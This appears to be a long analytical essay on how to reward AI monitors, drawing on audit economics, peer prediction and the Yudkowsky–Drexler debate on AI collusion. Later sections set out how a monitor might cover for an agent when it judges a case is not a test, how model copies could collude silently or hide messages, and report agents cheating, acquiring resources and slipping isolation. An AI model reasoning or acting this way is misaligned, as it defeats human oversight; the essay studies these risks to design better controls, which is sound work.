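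Under the old system, the audits were close to worthless. For soot and dust from boilers, auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit, while re-checks found 59% above it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' figures were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the re-check figures. The re-checks also found more very clean readings than the auditors reported, which dishonesty on the client's behalf doesn't explain. It was probably cheaper for auditors to write down a plausible number than to measure a low one, much as an AI monitor can report "no problem" without reading what it is supposed to check.

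Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut these false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully at the plants under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from attracting more honest firms. Average pollution from the plants also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, almost entirely because the dirtiest plants cleaned up, while the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The dirtiest plants had the most to fear because the regulator usually reserved closure notices and power cuts for extreme violations.

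Duflo and colleagues introduced random assignment, central payment and re-checks together, and also raised the typical fee, so they can't say how much each change contributed. The effect of the accuracy bonus is slightly easier to isolate because the bonus came a year later. When it started, the pollution that auditors reported at treated plants jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the comparison group, against a downward trend. That suggests the bonus had an effect of its own, but nobody randomised its timing, and auditors had already become more truthful in the first year, before the bonus began.

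The experiment is very good evidence against the old system, which in effect paid auditors for agreeing with the party they inspected. But it didn't include independent auditors who were paid for each violation they found, so a developer can't learn from it whether rewarding a monitor for accuracy works better than rewarding it for finding problems.

### Inspectors paid by result

Paying monitors for the problems they find also has a respectable record. Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older and disabled people, hires four private firms to look for payments it should not have made. Each firm keeps between 9% and 12.5% of what it recovers, after appeals. Shi (2023), in *Monitoring for Waste*, studied what happened after 2011, when Medicare let the firms challenge hospital stays as medically unnecessary. The firms' recoveries rose from $229 million in 2010 to $3.15 billion in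 2012.

Even these aggressive firms found nothing wrong in 57% of their manual reviews in 2011, although an algorithm had already picked out the claims as suspicious. In another 6%, they found that Medicare had paid the hospital too *little*. A reward for findings needs some way to confirm them. Here, hospitals could appeal, and a firm earned nothing on money it lost on appeal.

Shi compared neighbouring hospitals on either side of the borders between the auditing firms' territories, because some firms audited much more aggressively than others. Each extra percentage point in the share of admissions audited reduced admissions by 2%. Every dollar Medicare spent on this monitoring saved it $24 to $29. To see whether patients suffered, she used a later rule that made hospitals more likely to be audited over patients who reached the emergency room just after midnight than over those who came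 just before. Hospitals admitted fewer of the after-midnight patients, but those patients were no more likely to return within thirty days. Hospitals spent roughly $178 to $218 on administration for every $1,000 Medicare saved, mostly at the start, and some of that money bought software for judging whether an admission was necessary. By 2015 Medicare had scaled the audits back sharply and paused the programme to look into complaints from hospitals and others.

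About nine tenths of the savings came from admissions that never took place, and the firms earned nothing on those. Bova and his co-authors pointed out that a firm paid by the catch has no stake in deterrence, yet here the audits deterred admissions anyway. Two features of the case probably explain this. The auditors were reviewing bills already paid, so a hospital that expected an audit could not change what it had already done. And many unnecessary admissions were honest errors of judgement, which hospitals could reduce but not eliminate at will. The auditors were therefore slow to run out of improper bills to find, and Medicare cut the audits back before anyone could learn whether they eventually would. All four firms worked for a share of recoveries, so Shi's comparison measures the effect of more auditing. It can't show whether salaried auditors, or auditors paid for accuracy, would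 have done better.

One experiment did set payment by result against a scheme that also paid for accuracy. Khan, Khwaja and Olken (2016), in *Tax Farming Redux*, worked with the government of Punjab, Pakistan, where teams of three officials assess the property tax for 482 districts. They assigned some teams at random to one of three bonus schemes and kept the rest on their salaries:

- The first paid the team 20% to 40% of the revenue it collected above a benchmark based on past years.
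- The second added or subtracted about three quarters of a basic salary, depending on how the team ranked for accurate assessments and taxpayer satisfaction in an independent survey.
- The third replaced the revenue formula with a salary supplement, which a committee of senior officials adjusted by judging overall performance.

After two years, revenue under the first scheme was about 14% higher than in the comparison districts, and revenue under the second was 10% higher. The gain under the third, around 6%, was too small to distinguish from chance. The accuracy bonus did not improve accuracy. The surveyors measured error by valuing properties themselves and comparing their figures with the official ones. The second scheme's teams were slightly less accurate than the salaried teams, and the teams paid purely for revenue were about as accurate as the salaried teams.

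The second scheme was too weak a test to show that paying for accuracy doesn't work. It rewarded accuracy together with taxpayer satisfaction, and as Khan and colleagues point out, a taxpayer may be satisfied because a bribe has lowered his bill. The bonus depended on a team's rank in a survey of a small sample of its properties, while each extra rupee of revenue earned a definite share. The weak and noisy reward for accuracy had less effect than the strong and simple one for collections. Developers who combine several goals in one reward should expect the same problem.

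The revenue bonus had a cost that the totals conceal. Most owners in the districts with bonuses paid no more tax, but the going rate for a bribe rose by about a third. The extra revenue came from a small number of valuable properties that officials now assessed correctly. A simple bargaining model in the paper accounts for both. Let s be the official's share of the tax, and let a and b be what each rupee of evasion costs the taxpayer and the official in risk and bad conscience. The two gain by colluding as long as

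s + a + b < 1

The bonus changes the behavior only of officials who were already close to honest. If a and b add up to 0.5, a share of 0.3 raises the sum to only 0.8. The official and the taxpayer keep colluding, and the taxpayer pays a larger bribe to make up for the official's lost bonus. If a and b add up to 0.75, the same share raises the sum to 1.05, and the official reports the true value.

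### Finding out about misses

The main objection to rewarding a monitor for being right is that each of these schemes depends on somebody learning the truth afterwards. People tend to look into flags, as hospitals did when they appealed against findings they thought mistaken. But hardly anyone has a reason to reopen a case that the monitor passed, so a penalty for misses may never be applied. The monitor then earns the point for a correct pass every time it overlooks a problem.

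Random re-checks are one answer, and the Gujarat experiment shows that they can work at a modest rate. If the principal re-checks 20% of passed cases and the re-check always finds the truth, fining the monitor five times as much for each miss caught gives it the same expected loss as the original fine on every miss. Duflo and colleagues also offer tentative evidence that the mere prospect of a re-check may matter. Auditors who had recently had a reading unexpectedly re-checked at one of their comparison plants became more accurate at those plants.

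Re-checking takes a lot of work when problems are rare. The earlier monitor flags 30 of 1,000 transcripts and misses 5 of the 20 real problems. Re-checking 20% of the 970 it passed means carefully reading 194 transcripts to find, on average, one miss. About a third of the time, the re-check will find none, and the monitor will appear to have missed nothing. Re-checks were much easier in Gujarat, where violations were common and a re-check meant using the same instrument on the same chimney.

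The principal can get around the rarity of real problems by planting known ones, such as an unauthorised command in a transcript, and counting how many the monitor flags. Airport security tests X-ray screeners this way, by inserting images of weapons into scans of real luggage. Duflo and colleagues note that the economist David Rahman formalised the idea in 2012 as a contract in which the principal changes something at random and pays the inspector according to whether he reports the change. If a monitor catches 75 of a hundred planted problems, the principal can estimate its recall to within about nine percentage points without checking the transcripts it passed.

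The estimate holds for faults like the planted ones. People can plant only faults they have thought of, and a monitor in training may learn to recognise signs of planting, such as an abrupt change of style, yet still miss sabotage that an agent built into its work from the start. Bova and his co-authors describe a related problem for regulators. Where auditing succeeds, serious incidents become too rare to judge auditors by, so regulators start to judge them on how well they spot minor lapses. That is reasonable only if the same methods would also catch the serious ones.

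The transcripts without planted faults need checking too. A principal that plants faults in half of a set of transcripts usually assumes the other half are clean, but some may contain real problems that nobody noticed. A monitor that reports one is penalized for a false alarm, so it is again being rewarded for agreement rather than accuracy. Re-checking has the same flaw when the re-checker is less perceptive than the monitor.

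## The case for rewarding agreement

When the principal has no answer key, it may only be able to compare a monitor's verdict with somebody else's. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) describes four reasons an answer key may be missing, and all of them apply to monitors. There may be no objective fact, as when the question is whether an agent went too far. Only one party, such as the agent, may know the fact. The outcome may depend on the verdict, because if a monitor blocks a command, nobody learns what the command would have done. Or the truth may come out too late to train on.

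Developers already rely heavily on agreement. Qiu, Carroll and Allen point out in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) that the dominant ways of training and evaluating language models use feedback from people or from models trained on such feedback. A judge trained on human labels earns reward when its verdict matches a person's.

### Why a fallible reference can be good enough

The reference doesn't have to be right every time. Suppose it gives the wrong verdict with probability ε, whatever kind of case it is looking at, and the monitor puts the chance of a problem at p. The reference will then say "problem" with probability p(1 − ε) + (1 − p)ε, and a monitor rewarded for matching it should flag when this exceeds one half. Subtracting one half gives

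p(1 − ε) + (1 − p)ε − ½ = (1 − 2ε)(p − ½)

As long as ε is below one half, the right-hand side is positive exactly when p is above one half, so the monitor flags the same cases as it would under an accuracy reward. If the reference is wrong 30% of the time, a right verdict still earns more on average than a wrong one, but the advantage shrinks from 1 to 0.4. Because the advantage is smaller, the principal needs more training cases, but it doesn't need a better reference.

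In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) found something very similar when they trained language models on mathematics. One reward was for matching the correct answer, and the other was for matching the answer the model itself gave most often in 16 attempts. On five models, the two rewards changed the model's weights in the same direction, within measurement error. Randomly reversing up to 30% of the correct labels did not change the direction either, but reversing the same share by a fixed rule, which picked out the longest correct answers and the shortest incorrect ones, destroyed it. Training adds up small changes from hundreds of problems, so random errors cancel out and systematic errors accumulate. The model trained on correct answers still performed better at the end.

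The argument fails when the reference consistently misses one kind of problem, like the earlier human reviewer who misses most subtle sabotage. These errors are all in the same direction, so more data won't average them out.

### Paying for a prediction

Collecting human labels is slow, so a principal may want to have two monitors check each other. But rewarding them simply for matching is a bad idea. Miller and colleagues give the example of a buyer who has a bad experience with an eBay seller whose record is excellent. She still expects the next buyer to be satisfied, so if she is rewarded for agreeing with that buyer, she will not report her bad experience.

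Peer prediction is an alternative that rewards a monitor for how well its report predicts another monitor's. In one numerical example, two monitors read the same transcript, and half of all transcripts contain a problem. Each monitor independently notices nothing wrong in 85% of the transcripts without a problem and 45% of those with one.

1. Each monitor reports "fine" or "problem" without seeing the other's report.
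2. From the first report, the principal calculates how likely the second monitor is to say "fine". The answer is 71% if the first said "fine" and 54% if it said "problem".
3. The first monitor's score is the logarithm of the probability that this calculation gave to the second monitor's actual report.

Suppose the first monitor has noticed a problem and the second will report honestly. The second is still more likely than not to say "fine", so a reward for matching would favour hiding the problem. Peer prediction favours reporting it:

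| The first monitor reports | Score if the second says "fine" (54%) | Score if the second says "problem" (46%) | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "problem" (honest) | −0.62 | −0.78 | −0.69 |
| "fine" (dishonest) | −0.34 | −1.24 | −0.75 |

This is the logarithmic score from the previous section, with another monitor's report used in place of the truth. A monitor that noticed nothing wrong also does best by reporting honestly. Honest reporting is therefore a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither monitor gains by changing its behaviour while the other stays honest. As before, the principal can scale up the scores to make effort worthwhile. Here, reading the transcript improves the expected score by only about 0.024, so if the effort of reading is equivalent to losing 0.1 points, the principal must multiply the scores by just over four.

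Unfortunately, it is also an equilibrium for both monitors to say "fine" without reading anything. Each then scores −0.34 every time, whereas honest monitors average −0.63. If one monitor said "problem" instead, it would score −0.62, so neither has a reason to switch. Economists call this an uninformative equilibrium, because the reports don't depend on what anyone saw. This is a general weakness of the original method. Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett (2016), in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal*, note that honesty typically isn't the highest-scoring equilibrium, and they show how to modify the method so that it usually is.

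One fix is to reward a monitor only for how much its report improves the prediction. If every monitor always says "fine", one more "fine" improves nothing and earns zero, while the honest monitors in the example would average about 0.015. But the principal has to base its predictions on how the monitors actually behave. If it keeps assuming that they are honest and say "fine" 65% of the time, two monitors that always say "fine" earn about 0.09 each, six times the honest average.

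Even a score of zero may not move training out of this equilibrium. Many developers train with methods that compare each answer's reward with those of other answers in its group. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) studies a related scheme, the Bayesian Truth Serum, which rewards answers that are more common than the respondents predicted. If a whole group gives the same response, every member gets the same reward, so the group provides no training signal.

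Something like this has happened under plain majority voting. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, rewarded models for matching their own majority answer. Only models specialised in mathematics improved. A general model with 3 billion parameters got better at science questions at first, then collapsed after 500 training steps as it converged on a single output that maximised agreement.

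### Peer prediction with language models

Qiu and colleagues used peer prediction to train language models. Their version has a source, whose answer they want to score, a target, which answers the same question, and an expert, a separate model that tries to predict the target's answer. The source earns

log Pr(target's answer | source's answer) − log Pr(target's answer)

This is the repaired score, with the expert supplying the probabilities. The expert can be much weaker than the models it helps to score.

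In the main training experiment, Qiu and colleagues first made Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, less truthful by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then tried to undo the damage without answer keys. Four copies of Llama, one of them instructed to deceive, answered exam questions from 85 subjects, and an expert with only 135 million parameters supplied the predictions. Training on 120,000 pairs of high- and low-scoring answers recovered most of the lost accuracy and worked better than training on grades from an ordinary AI judge with 7 billion parameters.

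Peer prediction worked best when the expert was far weaker than the models being evaluated. Ordinary judges did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, but peer prediction still worked when the models were more than 100 times the expert's size. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a weak expert can't answer the question itself and has to rely on the source's answer, so a misleading answer makes its prediction worse and lowers the source's reward more than it would with a stronger expert.

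The results were much worse with stronger experts. With an expert of half a billion parameters, the correlation between an answer's score and its correctness was 0.19. With 7 billion parameters it was −0.16, compared with 0.24 for an ordinary judge of that size. The correlation between average score and average accuracy also varied by subject, from 0.80 in mathematics to roughly zero in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

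The method also depends on how many participants are honest. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive participants outscored honest ones when they made up at least half of a group of four. The method was more resistant to deception with a much smaller expert. The proofs cover a participant that deceives alone, not a group that colludes.

Qiu and colleagues also did not test monitors reviewing an agent's conduct. Their participants typically wrote 300 to 1,000 words, mostly reasoning, which gave the expert a lot of material to use. A monitor that answers only "fine" gives the expert almost none, so a developer using the method would probably have to score the monitor's written reasons as well as its verdict.

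### When problems are rare

An agreement reward, too, gives a high score to a monitor that passes every transcript without reading it. If 1% of transcripts contain problems, that monitor matches a perfect reference 99% of the time. A working monitor can score lower. Suppose it catches 75% of problems and raises false alarms on 1% of faultless transcripts. Out of 10,000 transcripts, it agrees with the reference on 75 faulty ones and 9,801 faultless ones, or 98.8%.

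Statisticians deal with this by subtracting the agreement that chance would produce. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure from 1960, is

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

where the expected agreement assumes that the two reviewers give each verdict as often as they really do, but at random. The monitor that passes everything scores zero, since chance alone explains its 99%. The working monitor scores about 0.54. A principal that rewards agreement should reward something like this.

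The correction doesn't help when the monitor and the reference overlook the same problems.

### Models that make the same mistakes

Agreement between independent reviewers can be strong evidence that they are right. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, had four models from different developers solve the same problems separately. On a mathematics test, all four agreed on 85% of the problems, and those unanimous answers were right 99.5% of the time. In training, agreement gave most of the improvement that correct labels did. But on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, unanimous answers were right only 76.9% of the time. Among the shared errors, Liu found models applying the same convention where it didn't fit, such as giving a quantity in the textbook's usual unit.

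Rewarding agreement suits mathematics because a problem has many possible wrong answers. Models that make different mistakes reach different answers, so a wrong answer seldom wins the vote. But a monitor usually has only two verdicts to choose from, so all the monitors that miss a problem give the same wrong verdict, which can then win.

Liu's formula for unanimous error shows how much this matters. Let a be each model's accuracy, ρ the correlation between the errors of two models, and k = 1/ρ − 1. If there is only one possible wrong answer, the chance that all three members of a panel give it is

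(1 − a) × ((1 − a)k + 1)/(k + 1) × ((1 − a)k + 2)/(k + 2)

Take three monitors that each miss 25% of real problems, and suppose that their misses are as correlated as the errors Liu measured on exam questions:

| The three monitors | Correlation of errors | Problems that all three miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fully independent | 0 | 1.6% |
| Models from different families | 0.47 | 11% |
| Different models from one family | 0.52 | 12% |
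| One model, run three times | 0.68 | 16% |

Using different developers' models helps a little, but the panel still misses about seven times as many problems as independent monitors would.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed CAPA, a measure of this similarity. It corrects for chance in the same way as kappa, but calculates the expected agreement from the models' accuracy. If two models are each 90% accurate on yes-or-no questions and err independently, they will both be right 81% of the time and both wrong 1% of the time, so they will agree 82% of the time by chance. If they actually agree 94% of the time, CAPA is (0.94 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about 0.67. For questions with more options, CAPA counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probability each model gave to every option.

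Goel and colleagues then had nine models judge the answers of 39 others. The judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Better models also tended to resemble the judges more, which explains some of the correlation, but it remained between 0.35 and 0.65 after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% to 41%).

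Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even across developers. This trend is a problem for plans to rely on agreement between models as they become too capable for humans to check. The data came from multiple-choice tests, and Goel and colleagues acknowledge that they have shown only a correlation between similarity and lenient judging, not that one causes the other.

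Changing the type of judge may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares how ordinary language models and cheaper, faster "decision models" grade work against a rubric. The two kinds of judge agreed with each other more than with the human raters, and the language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors.

### Choosing whom to agree with

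A principal that can make a few trustworthy checks should base rewards on them directly. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) considers settings such as a course where students grade one another and teaching assistants can re-grade some of the work. The simplest scheme rewards a student for agreeing with the assistant on the re-graded work and gives a fixed reward for the rest. It gave stronger guarantees of honesty than a large class of peer-prediction methods, with fewer re-grades. The surprise re-checks of pollution auditors in Gujarat worked in much the same way, using an independent reference in place of the truth.

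Rewarding a monitor for agreeing with the system it monitors has no such defence, but it can happen wherever the party under review influences the reviewer's reward. Miller and colleagues mention raters who withhold criticism to be nice or because they fear retaliation. Gujarat's old audit system let the audited party influence the auditor's reward, and training a code-review model on whether developers accept its comments creates a milder form of the same problem.

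An independent reference doesn't entirely remove the danger. Miller and colleagues discuss the economist Canice Prendergast's model of "yes men", in which a subordinate has both an opinion of a project and a hint of what the boss thinks. They conclude that no scoring rule based on the boss's report can extract the subordinate's opinion alone, because the hint also helps to predict that report. A monitor could be in the same position if the reference reviewer reads the agent's explanation and tends to believe it. The monitor could then earn its reward by repeating the explanation, whether or not it is true. This strategy would earn much less reward if the reference reviewer didn't see the explanation and worked from logs and test results that the agent could not edit.

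## The objection that AI systems may collude whatever they are paid

Rewarding a monitor for findings, accuracy or agreement only works if the monitor keeps up the rewarded behavior after training. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI built with present methods would kill everyone, don't think developers can count on that. They give their reasons in *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, a page accompanying their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

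Critics compare the plan to reward AI monitors for reporting problems to a city of sociopaths nominally governed by a few children. The sociopaths start out in rival factions, and the children keep a chest of treasure to reward anyone who informs on a plot. This stops working once the sociopaths can take the chest. Becker and Stigler's remedy for bribery was to make reporting an offence worth more than any bribe, but the children can't offer a reward worth more than the chest, which the sociopaths could take by colluding.

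Yudkowsky and Soares also object that extra AI systems add points of failure. They think that if a developer can't get one AI to do good work, adding more mostly produces a set-up too complicated for anyone to see where it will fail. A monitor also has to be capable enough to see through the monitored system's tricks, yet weak enough that nobody need worry about it turning on its developers.

The motive to collude also depends on the job. Misaligned systems that helped people build an aligned superintelligence would be giving up their own last chance at power. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the pressure to collude to be strongest when that work is almost finished. If so, a long record of honest monitoring is weak evidence of how the monitors would behave at that point.

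The argument about points of failure seems weaker than the rest. A monitor that can only raise flags does harm mainly by creating false confidence, just as a broken smoke alarm is worse than no alarm only if the owner relied on it and threw out the fire extinguisher. But Yudkowsky's more specific worry is that a monitor has to reason constantly about other minds and about deception. He would rather give an AI a narrow engineering problem and stop the research if the AI began to think about minds at all.

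### Why a reward need not become a goal

Unlike an employee, who knows about the wage and wants it, a model need not want the score that shapes its behaviour in training, or even represent it. Eric Drexler disagrees with Yudkowsky about collusion but shares this premise. His *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) has a section headed "RL systems do not seek RL rewards" (RL is reinforcement learning).

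Three monitors could flag exactly the same cases in training for different reasons. One aims to report accurately. Another has learned what high-scoring flags tend to look like. The third would prefer to cover for other AI systems, but flags them because it expects its developers to retrain it if they catch it doing so. All three earn the same reward, so training on that reward does not favour the honest one.

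The reluctant monitor's choice comes down to a simple inequality. Let v be the value it places on letting one piece of misconduct through, L what it would lose if its developers caught it, and t its estimate of the chance that the case is a test. It covers for the other system when

(1 − t)·v > t·L, or t < v / (v + L)

If L is 99 times v, even a 1% suspicion that the case is a test is enough to deter the monitor from colluding. But this holds only while tests look like real cases. A monitor that can tell them apart will set t to zero in real cases, and then no penalty is large enough to deter it. The reward from training doesn't appear in the inequality unless the monitor values it.

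A monitor can also fail outside its training without colluding. In June 2026 Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the original debate proposal, described an example to Tom Reed, a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast. Around 2022, Irving's team at DeepMind trained a chatbot called Sparrow to answer factual questions without saying anything racist. When they then trained it to write poetry, its factual answers stayed free of racism, but it readily wrote horribly racist poems. For the same reason, a monitor that reliably flags sabotage in code could miss it in a research plan. Reed suggested that more capable models would carry good behaviour over to new tasks more reliably. Irving thought this might be true, but said developers are relying on it too heavily.

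### Copies that don't need to talk

Two copies of one model may not need a secret agreement to collude. Suppose two copies debate before a judge, and each values winning at k, losing at −k, and getting the judge to accept some falsehood they both favour at b. If both promote the falsehood, each has an even chance of winning, so each expects b overall. If one promotes it and the other exposes it, the one that exposes it gets k and the other gets −k. If both are honest, each expects 0.

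Now let r be the chance, by one copy's estimate, that the other will make the same choice as it does. Promoting the falsehood is worth r·b − (1 − r)·k, and exposing it is worth (1 − r)·k. Collusion therefore comes out ahead when

b > 2k(1 − r) / r

If the opponent is unpredictable (r = 0.5), the falsehood has to be worth twice as much as winning for collusion to be worthwhile. At r = 0.9 it has to be worth only about a fifth as much as winning, and at r = 1 any shared preference for the falsehood is enough. A model facing an exact copy of itself that reads the same text has good reason to estimate that r is near 1.

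Philosophers disagree about whether it is rational to treat one's own choice as evidence about someone else's, but two copies of a model don't have to reason this way for the problem to arise. If the model's weights incline one copy to be lenient, they incline the other to be lenient too.

Collusion would be easier still if AI systems could send each other messages. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) reviews the evidence that they can coordinate with or without communicating. In 2024, Motwani and colleagues showed that agents built on language models can hide secrets from an overseer in ordinary-looking text. In 2020, Calvano and colleagues had simple learning programs set prices in a simulated market. The programs learned to keep prices above the competitive level, although they couldn't communicate and nobody had programmed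 them to collude.

The pricing programs colluded because of their rewards, since each earned more when prices stayed high. Their behaviour shows that silent coordination is easy to learn, but not that it survives a change of incentives. In a related simulation that Idowu and colleagues describe, Chica and colleagues penalised programs for pricing above the market average. The larger the penalty, the less the programs colluded, until collusion had almost disappeared. So changing the rewards works for simple programs that are still learning from them. Yudkowsky and Soares, however, are worried about much more capable systems, whose preferences formed during training and may not change when the rewards do.

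Such systems are no longer entirely hypothetical. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a post marking the book's first anniversary, point to the OpenAI agents that spent the summer coordinating to cheat on tasks and acquire resources. The agents argued with one another, applied pressure and chose leaders. This makes it hard to argue that AI agents can't organise themselves. But these agents worked side by side on similar tasks, whereas a colluding monitor would have to side with the agent it is checking.

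### Drexler's case that collusion is fragile

Drexler wants to use superhuman AI systems to work on AI safety without trusting any one of them. In his view, an arrangement of systems can be trustworthy even if the individual systems aren't. *Reframing Superintelligence* lists conditions that make collusion easier or harder, and his 2025 restatement, *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, adds a condition about communication.

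| Collusion is easier when | Collusion is harder when |
|---|---|
| few systems have to take part | many systems have to take part |
| it works even if some of them defect | it fails unless all of them join |
| the systems share a history and objectives | their histories differ and some have opposed objectives |
| any two of them can communicate | information passes through a few limited channels |
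| they meet repeatedly and see what the others do | each makes a single decision, mostly unobserved |
| all of them know that these conditions hold | they lack shared knowledge of their situation |

Drexler argues that the conditions on the right are easy to arrange and that developers often want them anyway. Several different systems will usually produce a better answer than one. Different critics catch more bad answers, and any one critic could expose a conspiracy. A fixed model that carries no memory from one problem to the next can't build up a relationship. He thinks that even a superintelligence that worked out that others existed would also work out that many were unlike it and that joining them in deceiving people was risky.

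Numbers help a great deal if the critics are independent. Suppose that each critic has only a 10% chance of reporting a conspiracy it has noticed. The chance that all n of them keep quiet is 0.9ⁿ. But suppose there is also a 30% chance that something they have in common, such as their training, leads all of them to keep quiet. The chance of silence is then 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.9ⁿ:

| Critics | All silent, if independent | All silent, with a 30% chance of a common cause |
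|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 93% |
| 2 | 81% | 87% |
| 20 | 12% | 39% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 30% |

With a common cause, adding critics never brings the risk below 30%. Drexler's condition about diversity therefore matters more than his condition about numbers. Acting whenever any single critic objects also increases false alarms. If each of 20 independent critics wrongly flags 1% of faultless cases, at least one of them will flag about 18% of those cases.

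The list is also a fairly damning description of how developers often use monitors. They commonly use one of their own models to monitor an agent that may run on the same model. Only two parties need to collude, they share a history, and they may interact thousands of times, so Drexler's argument doesn't defend this arrangement.

Some of his conditions are also harder to maintain than to specify. He assumes that developers can control what information reaches each system. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents in the Hugging Face attack from one another, but the agents exchanged messages through a shared software cache. He also had in mind systems that answer questions by making one-off decisions without memory, which doesn't describe agents that work for days and keep notes.

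### Yudkowsky's answer, and a position in between

Drexler published the argument again in 2022, and Yudkowsky replied to him. Yudkowsky thinks it is hubris to expect that people can get twenty systems much smarter than they are to inform on one another if all twenty would do better by cooperating. In his view, each system could estimate how likely the others were to cooperate, and join in if the chance was high enough. The incentives would then fail in a way their designers hadn't anticipated.

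Two AI systems could have reason to collude even if they wanted different things. Suppose each wants control of the world, valuing its own control at 1 and both the other's control and being shut down at 0. Getting rid of human oversight and tossing a coin for control is worth 0.5 to each, while informing on each other until people shut both of them down is worth 0. To remove the advantage of the coin toss, each would have to dislike the other's control as much as it wanted its own. The coin toss would then be worth ½ × 1 + ½ × (−1) = 0, the same as being shut down. A developer can easily make the *rewards* in a debate add up to zero, but that doesn't make the debaters' preferences about the rest of the world add up to zero. Yudkowsky doubts that anyone could deliberately give two systems exactly opposite preferences with today's training methods.

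One objection is that AI allies with conflicting aims have strong reasons to betray each other later, and that one of them might prefer an alliance with people. Yudkowsky answers that people couldn't join such an alliance because they can't predict an AI's decisions well enough to know whether it would keep the agreement. If people could predict this, they could bargain with a single AI and wouldn't need several.

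Drexler wasn't persuaded. He thinks that dismissing a promising approach requires something close to a theorem, and he agrees with Paul Christiano that the usual argument for robust collusion leaves its assumptions unstated. Yudkowsky doesn't expect a proof. He accepts that people might keep relatively weak systems from cooperating, but asks how such systems would stop somebody else's much stronger AI from causing a catastrophe months later. Drexler would have the weaker systems design and build defences before the stronger ones arrive.

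Much of the disagreement is about what the systems are for. Checking whether a current coding agent falsified a test is a far smaller task than saving the world. Yudkowsky's concession may well cover that kind of check, but it covers less as the monitored systems improve.

It is also possible that Drexler is right about large, carefully designed groups and Yudkowsky about pairs. In a debate between two very capable models, each needs only the other's cooperation to collude, and the basic rules don't limit what they can signal to each other through their arguments. Collusion is much harder to organise among twenty varied critics with narrow roles and little contact. On this view, debate is one of the worse places to rely on opposed incentives, even though its rewards are the most sharply opposed.

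A safer option is to let an AI affect how fast a procedure runs but not whether its result is correct. For example, an AI could suggest where a program should look for a proof, while a simple checker accepts only valid proofs. A colluding AI could waste time but couldn't get a false result accepted. This approach is less useful for monitors. Requiring proof protects the principal from invented problems, but a monitor that covers for an agent reports nothing, so there is no claim to check. The principal would have to require the agent to prove that its work is sound. That is feasible for some programs, but hardly for showing that an agent stayed within the spirit of its permissions.

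### Irving and Yudkowsky in August 2026

Irving is now chief scientist of Resolution, a new research organisation that works on aligning superintelligence. In August 2026 he debated Yudkowsky for 90 minutes at the ILIAD III conference, and gustaf (2026) published the exchange in *Transcript*. They began by stating beliefs they expected the other to reject, and each could raise a hand to show strong disagreement. Yudkowsky opened by claiming that current human institutions, or anything close to them, cannot align superintelligence. Irving signalled strong disagreement.

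But in his interview with 80,000 Hours two months earlier, he said that none of the current methods for having models supervise one another definitely works at scale. Present models can manage only a couple of turns of adversarial argument before their accuracy drops sharply, whereas people can debate for hours. When Reed asked him when AI development should slow down, he said "now". Irving and Yudkowsky seem to agree much more about the state of the methods than about whether people can find better ones.

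UK AISI's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), which Irving co-wrote, lists what debate would still need, including a solution to the obfuscated-arguments problem, good human input and a guarantee that training explores enough strategies. Exploration matters for collusion because training can only reinforce what a model tries, so if two debaters never attack each other's lies, neither receives the reward for doing so.

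Even with all of this in place, the sketch's solution is adequate only in low-stakes contexts, where no single failure is disastrous and further training can correct mistakes. It isn't meant for the high-stakes situation Yudkowsky and Soares describe, in which the systems collude once and there is no further training.

### Three reasons for a missing flag

A principal who learns that a monitor passed serious misconduct cannot tell from that alone why it did so. The monitor may have colluded, meaning that it recognised the problem and covered it up. But it may also have missed the problem, or judged the work too favourably because the work was its own or resembled its own.

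Debaters can fail to expose an error without colluding, as in Irving's account of how researchers discovered obfuscated arguments. At OpenAI, Beth Barnes had people debate the answers to physics problems before a judge who didn't know the material. Some debaters won by making a long, vague argument whose flaw neither side could find and insisting that an opponent who knew of a flaw would point to it. An observer who later learned that the argument was wrong, and that nobody had exposed the error, might easily suspect the two sides of working together.

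AI monitors that share training data are especially easy to mistake for colluding, because similar systems can behave as though they had coordinated when they merely have the same tendencies. Idowu and colleagues call this the fundamental challenge of monitoring for collusion. The monitors in the previous section that missed the same problems may not have colluded.

Language models' tendency to favour their own work is well documented. *Model Organisms of Collusion* (Rivera, Spiesberger and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Arjun Panickssery and colleagues, which found that models used as graders systematically favour their own output, and evidence from 2025 that they favour AI-written text more generally. The 2024 study also found that models trained to recognise their own writing favoured it more strongly. This suggests that familiarity is part of the cause, and that a model can favour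 its own writing without any loyalty.

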